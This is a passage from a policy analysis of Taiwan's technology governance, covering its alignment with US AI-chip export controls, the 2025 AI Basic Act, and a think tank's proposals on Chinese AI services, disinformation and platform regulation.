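Washington also needs its allies' help with export controls. In *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a CSIS study, Allen and Goldston (2025) found that many American allies had no equivalent of the Entity List or the Foreign Direct Product Rule, though most could introduce some controls of their own on advanced chips and equipment. They argued that the success of the American strategy depended on whether allies could introduce such controls. Taiwan matters more than most allies because it makes the vast majority of the world's AI chips.

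Taiwan has its own reasons to avoid a quarrel with the United States. The Control Yuan (監察院), the state's watchdog, investigated reports that four Taiwanese companies had helped Huawei build chip factories in China, and warned that the United States might retaliate if it believed Taiwan was helping China advance its technology. In November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security made a similar threat in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), saying that countries that tolerate evasion of the newest US chip rule may face import restrictions or tighter limits on the advanced chips they can buy.

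Under the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade and an earlier memorandum, the United States agreed to cut its "reciprocal" tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20 to 15 per cent, and Taiwanese firms pledged to invest at least $250 billion. The agreement also has provisions on aligning export controls. Yee (2026), in *The U.S.-Taiwan ART's Export Control Puzzle*, asks what that alignment requires. It could mean adopting the same list of buyers as the United States or, more loosely, restricting the same kinds of trade by Taiwan's own methods. DSET's proposal is compatible only with the looser reading.

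The economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, also seems to favour the looser reading. In October 2026 he said that Taiwan's measures on some controlled items would correspond to American ones because of its commitments in the agreement, according to the Liberty Times (自由時報) report *台灣出手了！龔明鑫證實：AI晶片違規輸中恐負刑責* (2026). Because he said only "some" items, Taiwan would still have room for choice. Taiwan's reward for aligning has also become less secure, since the US Supreme Court ruled against the reciprocal tariffs in the month the agreement was signed.

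Automatic copying has a drawback even for people who want strict controls. Washington adds and removes names for its own reasons, which can include a bargain with Beijing, and Taiwan would have to copy the removals as well as the additions. If Taiwan listed a buyer on its own evidence, it could keep the restriction after Washington dropped its own.

### The objections from industry and Beijing

Taiwanese manufacturers still have a large customer in China for the goods at issue. The Taiwanese portal Yam News reported on 7 December 2026 that chips and electronic components make up more than 80 per cent of what Taiwan sells there. When news of possible curbs on AI chips broke in June, shares in the server makers Gigabyte and Asustek fell by as much as 3.2 and 4.4 per cent. Gigabyte has since paused some server orders for Southeast Asia, which accounts for 20 to 25 per cent of its server business,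 while it waits for export licences.

Gigabyte's delay, however, results from a new American rule, which would apply regardless of Taiwan's law. If Taiwan copied the rule, companies that already comply with it would have little extra cost. The cost would fall mainly on firms whose goods American law does not cover and on firms that now ignore that law.

Up to early 2025, close alignment with the United States had not imposed major financial costs on Taiwanese firms, according to the Global Taiwan Institute's *How Taiwan's Chip Industry Navigates US Industrial Policy and Export Controls* (2025). But Chinese customers may have stockpiled before restrictions took effect, which would have hidden some of the loss, and the American rules have since become much broader. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, argues that the costs fall unevenly on allied economies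 and that the United States should offset them if it wants lasting support from its allies.

Chinese law adds a risk that compensation would not remove. In April 2026 Beijing introduced rules that let it retaliate when others cut off its access to key products. A researcher at Taipei's Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research warned that Taiwanese engineers working in Shanghai and elsewhere could face prosecution or a ban on leaving China, Yam News reported. A company that obeyed Taiwan's law could then expose its staff in China to these penalties.

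After Taiwan listed Huawei and SMIC in 2025, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson accused the DPP of "kneeling and ingratiating themselves with the US". According to Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, China's Taiwan Affairs Office said in October 2026 that efforts to hold back Chinese technology companies were the real source of risk to the chip supply chain.

China is the target of the controls and would presumably object to any version of them, so its complaint does little to help Taiwan choose between copying the American controls and judging for itself. The charge could still hurt at home if ministers had no better reason for restricting a buyer than that Washington had done so. Wang's report offers a better reason, arguing that Taiwan knows from experience where the supply chain's bottlenecks are and should use that knowledge to shape the controls as well as comply with them.

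Taiwan's leaders are uneasy about restricting their most successful industry. In 2025 they curbed chip exports to South Africa in a dispute over the location of Taiwan's de facto embassy, but reversed the decision two days later. According to The Straits Times, the foreign minister said afterwards that Taiwan did not want to use semiconductors as a weapon.

### Whether controls work

Charles Wessner, also of CSIS, holds that export controls delay China but cannot secure a lasting lead. On this view, the country that imposes them stays ahead only if its own industry uses the delay to improve.

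The Cold War offers some support. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) examines CoCom, the committee through which Western governments restricted sales of technology to the Soviet bloc. The controls grew over time, which weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect. The Soviet Union still obtained key technologies. The article describes today's controls on China as similarly porous.

A separate article in The Diplomat (2025) applied the same doubts to Taiwan. It predicted that China would reroute imports through intermediaries and that Taiwanese export controls would give China another reason to make its own high-end chips. The rapid gains of Chinese chip-equipment makers in 2025 fit the second prediction, although Beijing was subsidising them anyway.

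The smuggling cases of 2026 can support either side. Buyers in China can evidently get around the controls, but they also want servers with Nvidia's chips enough to take the risk, which suggests that Chinese substitutes are not yet good or plentiful enough.

Delaying China may also be worth more to Taiwan than to the United States. Americans who care about technological leadership want to know whether the lead will last, but Taiwanese defence planners have to worry about which weapons China can build in the next few years, so a delay of that length could matter a great deal to them.

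Whether controls work is a separate question from who should choose the buyers. Someone who doubts that controls work might still favour full alignment to keep good relations with Washington, while someone who thinks they work might prefer DSET's selective approach because the CoCom experience suggests that a shorter list is easier to enforce. DSET has answered the question of who should choose more clearly than the question of whether controls work. Wang's figures measure how closely two lists match, and the lists could match perfectly while smuggling continued.

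### The rules at the end of 2026

The government's main plan, which concerns products, grew out of a smuggling case. On 20 May 2026, according to the Taiwanese edition of the Epoch Times, coast guard investigators from Keelung, a port near Taipei, caught people from the computer trade who were allegedly smuggling high-end AI servers from the American company Super Micro to China. Officials suspected that the people they detained that month had already sent at least one batch to Hong Kong through Japan. Taiwan's entity list does little to block such a route, because smugglers can name a buyer who isn't listed.

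Kung confirmed in October that Taiwan would put AI servers and advanced chips on its list of controlled goods. Shipping them to China without permission would then be a crime under the Trade Act. The restrictions may cover every customer in China, including those not on the entity list. Like the American restrictions, they would probably apply to chips above a certain level of processing power. The plan would make much of DSET's review unnecessary for these goods, because it would no longer matter whether a Chinese buyer was on the list. The review would still matter for other strategic goods and for buyers outside China.

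*Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026) reports that the ministry also plans to align its regulations with the Foreign Direct Product Rule. Taiwan might make a modest change and require its own licence for goods that the American rule already covers. Or it might make a very large one and claim authority over goods that companies in other countries make with Taiwanese technology, as Washington does with American technology.

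Some DPP legislators want to go further by amending the Trade Act. Their proposed Article 13-2 would require permission to send specified chips, wafer materials, components and chipmaking equipment to China, including through third countries. Offenders could face up to ten years in prison and fines of NT$5 million to NT$10 million. The legislature held a hearing on the amendment on 2 November. According to Taiwanese media cited by Sputnik, the International Trade Administration replied that existing law already lets it extend its lists. The ministry can therefore control AI chips without a vote, but the heavier penalties would need support from opposition lawmakers.

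Even without a vote, the decision involves several parts of the government. Kung said in June that he had to consult national security officials, the finance ministry and the NSTC, according to the Central News Agency report *AI晶片輸中管制加嚴 經長：已著手修法會盡快處理* (2026). The NSTC, DSET's sponsor, therefore has a say in the policy. In October Kung announced no starting date for the new controls, and on 7 December the economy ministry was still drafting them.

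American rules have changed in the meantime. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed an American licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer belongs to an American company that meets certain reporting requirements. The same rule makes it harder for foundries to show that they may export advanced chips for designers in countries under restriction. It also limits exports to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Taiwan's plan, as Kung has described it, covers shipments to China, so it would not stop a Chinese company from renting Taiwanese-built servers in Malaysia.

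## AI law and Chinese disinformation

DSET's democratic governance programme studies Chinese technology and information entering Taiwan, such as chatbots with users in Taiwan and propaganda aimed at Taiwanese voters. The programme also covers AI policy, but there is little public record of its work on Taiwan's own AI law. Its best-documented work is a 2024 report on AI-generated disinformation, a January 2026 report on Chinese AI services and the essays of its deputy director, You-Hao Lai.

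Kai-Shen Huang, an Oxford-trained anthropologist who also studied law, still directed the programme in January 2026, according to the Taipei Times. A 2026 speaker profile from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute lists him at Academia Sinica's law institute and does not mention DSET, so he may have changed jobs. Lai is a practising lawyer who once advised the president of Taiwan's highest judicial body, according to the Hoover Institution's *The Fimi Challenge* (2026).

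### How the AI Basic Act came about

The NSTC published the first draft of the AI Basic Act on 15 July 2024, after consulting companies, officials and academics, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs. The draft required that ministry to build a framework for classifying AI risks. AmCham Taiwan's *Explaining Taiwan's AI Basic Act* (2024) pointed out that it did not clearly define how the ministry would work with other agencies. The draft acknowledged that AI could leave people isolated or unemployed, but AmCham found no basic human rights protections or remedies in it. The NSTC defended the draft.

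In 2025 the ministry took over the bill. Two legislative committees reviewed it on 4 August but passed only three provisions and left most of the rest to cross-party talks, the Taipei Times reported. The cabinet approved its own draft on 28 August, about six weeks after the date by which DPP legislators had asked to see it. K&L Gates' *Taiwan's Executive Yuan Has Passed the Draft Bill of the Basic Act* (2025) describes this draft as a slightly revised version of the NSTC's. The cabinet did not want to create a new regulator and named the Ministry of Digital Affairs as the responsible authority.

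Legislators reversed that choice in the Act they passed on 23 December 2025, which puts the NSTC in charge. In *Taiwan's AI Basic Act passed, but poses further questions about AI regulations*, Chuang and Kuo asked how the NSTC would handle such heavy responsibilities, and whether it or the ministry should manage the detailed regulations.

According to Baker McKenzie (2026), the cabinet must set up a National AI Strategy Special Committee, and the ministry must develop a risk classification in line with international ones. Article 2 of the Act leaves matters in another agency's field to that agency, so the health ministry, for example, would deal with medical AI.

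The Act came into force on 14 January 2026 and contains seven principles:

- development that is sustainable and benefits society
- respect for human autonomy
- protection of privacy and careful handling of data
- security against attacks and failures
- openness about how AI systems reach their results
- fair treatment of everyone, without discrimination
- accountability

The principles set out how the government should promote AI. The human autonomy principle requires it to allow for human oversight, and the privacy principle requires it to minimize the use of personal data. The principles put no direct duties on private firms, whose obligations come from other laws, such as the Personal Data Protection Act, and from any rules agencies later base on the risk classification. The ministry was already working on that classification in 2025, according to TIPLO's *Taiwan's AI Basic Act clears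 legislature*.

### A model for Asia or a castle in the air

Supporters see the Act's brevity as a strength. *Taiwan's AI Basic Act Can Be a Model for Asia* (Mok and Chu, 2026) recommends the 20-clause law to other countries in the region. A short framework lets each agency regulate AI in its own field and revise its rules as the technology changes. In Taiwan, it also means the government does not have to seek a divided legislature's consent to every revision. Taiwan's office in Singapore is helping to publicise the law abroad through a June report by the Global Alliance for Taiwan Technology and Diplomacy (2026).

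Human rights groups wanted more in the law itself. The Taiwan Association for Human Rights' *The Fundamental Law of Artificial Intelligence is a castle in the air* complained that the 2024 draft had no concrete plan for governing how developers build and deploy AI. It also objected to Article 5, which required officials to interpret other laws so as to "not hinder the development of new technologies". An agency could have used that wording to excuse weak enforcement of privacy law. During the cross-party talks, the Judicial Reform Foundation's *Is Anyone There?* warned that misuse of AI could turn existing injustices into a self-reinforcing loop. For instance, a lender's system trained on biased past decisions would keep refusing the same people, and its refusals would become the data for the next system.

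Both groups wrote before the final vote, but their main worry still applies. The Act's principles are addressed to the government, so they do little for someone harmed by a company's AI. The supporters will have a good case that other countries should copy the Act only if agencies turn the risk classification into binding rules for dangerous uses, because without such rules the Act is a statement of intent.

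### DSET's silence on its sponsor's law

DSET appears to have published no position on either draft or the final Act, and there is no basis for crediting it with any of the Act's provisions, though its researchers may have advised officials privately. Charles Mok moderated the Stanford launch of DSET's 2024 disinformation report, but his article with Chu is their own work.

DSET has a conflict of interest over the Act because the legislature put the NSTC, DSET's sponsor, in charge of it. Under the cabinet's draft, another ministry would have run the law, and DSET could have assessed it as an outsider. The NSTC's role helps DSET as an adviser, since the officials who receive its work can act on it. But it also makes criticism riskier, because a finding that the NSTC was coordinating badly would embarrass DSET's sponsor. DSET could fault the digital ministry's risk classification with little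 to lose. Outsiders cannot tell whether DSET has kept quiet about the Act out of agreement, caution or lack of interest.

DSET's proposals on Chinese AI go further than the Act because they would put binding duties on private providers, but DSET has not presented them as a criticism of the law.

### What Chinese AI services may do with data

DSET released those proposals on 21 January 2026, a week after the Act came into force, in a report called *The Authoritarian Gaze*. Only press accounts of its contents are available. DSET's researchers read the privacy policies of ten Chinese generative AI services and found three ways for foreign users' data to reach the Chinese state, Taiwan News reported:

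- The service stores the data in China. DeepSeek and Baidu AI Search, which companies registered in China operate, both do this.
- The service shares data with other companies in its group. Nine of the ten policies allow it, Talkie AI's being the exception, so data can flow to China even from a service registered in Singapore.
- The Chinese government asks for the data. All ten services state that they comply with requests they consider lawful.

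Lai gave the example of Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media app also known as RedNote. After Taiwan restricted access to the app in December 2025, the company moved its overseas users to a Singapore entity, but its policy still allowed sharing within the group.

Privacy policies are a reasonable place to start because they are public and easy to compare, but they only set out what a company permits itself to do. The press accounts mention no test that followed a Taiwanese user's data to China. Western companies also commonly promise to obey lawful requests. DSET's case therefore depends on Chinese law, and Lai said that no legal or judicial guarantees protect people from intrusive Chinese AI. He added that a model can infer things its users never disclosed, such as a pregnancy from a question about unscented soap.

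Taiwan's National Security Bureau had tested five Chinese AI apps against 15 security indicators and found that Doubao and Yuanbao each violated ten and DeepSeek eight, OCAC News reported. All five asked for users' location and collected screenshots. Their answers about relations between China and Taiwan tended to follow Beijing's official line. The bureau's tests are better evidence of how the apps behave than DSET's reading of the policies, which shows what the apps' owners could do with the data they collect.

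Press accounts differ on what DSET proposed. The Taipei Times reported that DSET wanted Taiwan and its allies to ban Chinese-funded AI models. Taiwan News described a narrower plan, with the slogan "defend, screen, rally", in which governments would bar Chinese-controlled AI from official use, set stricter conditions for market entry, and agree with allies on rules for sending data across borders. TaiwanPlus reported that some speakers at the launch preferred careful reviews of foreign models to outright bans alone. The narrower plan is also more consistent with Lai's later writing.

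It also fits the evidence better, because findings about privacy policies apply to services that run on the provider's computers. DeepSeek also publishes models that a Taiwanese company can download and run on its own machines without sending anything to China. Their answers might still be biased, but bias is a different problem from data collection, and a ban on all Chinese models would need separate evidence of it.

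Chou Chih-ho of the digital ministry's Cyber Security Administration said at the launch that Taiwan generally bans government agencies and employees from using Chinese software, services and hardware. That already keeps most Chinese AI out of official use, so the new part of DSET's plan is the screening of services for the general public. Tu Yu-yin, a professor at Tamkang University, argued at the launch that information security systems were not the main issue. She wanted people to understand what they were doing online, and expected Taiwan to create an independent agency to protect personal data. DSET's screening would need such a regulator to check whether companies kept their promises.

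### Policy research and monitoring

DSET's earlier report on disinformation, *GenAI and Democracy*, dealt with Taiwan's presidential election of January 2024. Huang launched it at Stanford University that October. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's announcement of the event, also titled *GenAI and Democracy* (2024), said the report would explain how Taiwan had used regulation against disinformation and would offer technical solutions for other democracies. The announcement does not include any of the report's findings.

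Other organisations have published better-documented findings on that election. Doublethink Lab reported within a week of the vote that China had increased its efforts and turned to influencers and generative AI. According to Taiwan News, the group's analysts said they found it hard to separate manipulation from genuine opinion, so it was unclear how much the campaign had influenced voters. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *AI-Generated Disinformation in the 2024 Taiwan Presidential Election* (2025) concluded that the disinformation did not sway the result but contributed to political polarisation.

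Jerry Yu, a senior analyst at Doublethink Lab, trained part-time analysts and managed data collection during the 2022 and 2024 elections, while Lai works on law and policy at DSET. Both spoke at a Hoover Institution symposium in March 2026, where their biographies described these different roles.

The Information Environment Research Center (IORG), which the Taipei Times calls the Information Operations Research Group, studies the stories that China spreads and who believes them. Its September 2025 report was about cognitive warfare, the use of information, true or false, to change how another society thinks and makes decisions. IORG found that Chinese campaigns had centred on "Taiwan defeatism", the idea that resistance is futile and unification inevitable. TikTok users were more likely than others to approve of China and to be pessimistic about Taiwan's economy. TikTok may change people's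 views, but people who already like China may also be more willing to use a Chinese app.

DSET needs this kind of work. Lai wants the law to make platforms detect coordinated fake accounts, and a regulator would need people who can recognise such accounts to enforce that duty. But the monitoring groups have reason to keep some distance from the state. IORG's *Taiwan Counters FIMI* urges the government not to control or directly coordinate civil society, and to help build independent sources of funding. An accusation that an account is run for Beijing is more believable from a group that does not depend on the government, especially when the account criticises the ruling party. DSET has an NSTC grant, so it would be badly placed to make such an accusation.

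A policy brief from the Global Taiwan Institute (2026), drawing on 18 months of work at Doublethink Lab, emphasises how freely Taiwanese groups can communicate with citizens and political leaders. Lai doubts that civil society can cope alone. In *From Content to Structure in Democratic Self-Defense*, he agrees that fact-checking and media literacy worked for years, but says that large volumes of state propaganda increasingly overwhelm them. He wants the government to do more because individuals and associations cannot impose obligations on platforms.

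### How to resist manipulation without censorship

Many Taiwanese distrust government regulation of speech because they remember four decades of martial law. In 2022 the government proposed a Digital Intermediary Services Act, modelled on the European Union's rules for online platforms. Opposition parties compared its emergency restrictions on content to state censorship, and the government dropped the bill within months.

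Without such a law, the government used an anti-fraud act in December 2025 to block RedNote, which had more than three million users in Taiwan. Critics said the government's stated reason was too narrow and the block was disproportionate and largely ineffective. Just Security's *The Tightrope Walk of Democratic Defense* uses the case to argue for a different approach. Lai appears to have written the essay, since its author describes research on Chinese privacy policies that matches DSET's report.

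The essay rejects as a model for Taiwan the 2024 American law that required ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to sell the app or face a ban. ByteDance had an American subsidiary to sell, whereas Taiwanese users reach TikTok through a Singapore company that serves several Asian markets. The essay prefers the later deal that kept TikTok running in the United States. That deal keeps American users' data in an American company's cloud, retrains the recommendation algorithm on that data and gives a majority American-owned venture the final decision on content moderation. ByteDance still owns the algorithm, and the essay accepts that retraining may not remove its biases.

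In his June 2026 essay, Lai broadly proposes regulating how platforms and AI systems operate instead of judging what people say on them. He outlines three sets of rules. Privacy law would limit the collection and transfer of the personal data that propagandists use to target people. Safety standards would make AI systems harder to misuse. Platform rules would require companies to find and reduce coordinated fake activity and trace the covert foreign money behind it. Companies under authoritarian control would face stricter versions of all three as a condition of entering the market. Lai would keep narrow rules against incitement and plainly illegal content, and he wants courts to review what the government does.

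Lai's approach is better than asking officials to decide what is true, because a rule against running a thousand fake accounts applies whatever the accounts say. Lai claims only that it eases the conflict with free speech. Officials would still have to distinguish a covert operation from a real campaign whose supporters post the same slogans, and Doublethink Lab's experience in 2024 suggests they would often be unsure.

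The penalty is a harder problem because, if RedNote refused the conditions, the government would have to exclude it or back down. Exclusion would cut off the same three million users as the 2025 block, though the company would at least have had a chance to meet published rules first. The stricter rules for Chinese companies would also have to pass a legislature that, as the Just Security essay acknowledges, is deeply divided over China.

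Taiwan's market is small enough for a large platform to leave, so the essay calls for major democracies to adopt the same standards. It suggests starting with the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules Forum, which Taiwan and the United States helped found. That forum deals with personal data, so governments would need another arrangement for algorithms and fake accounts.
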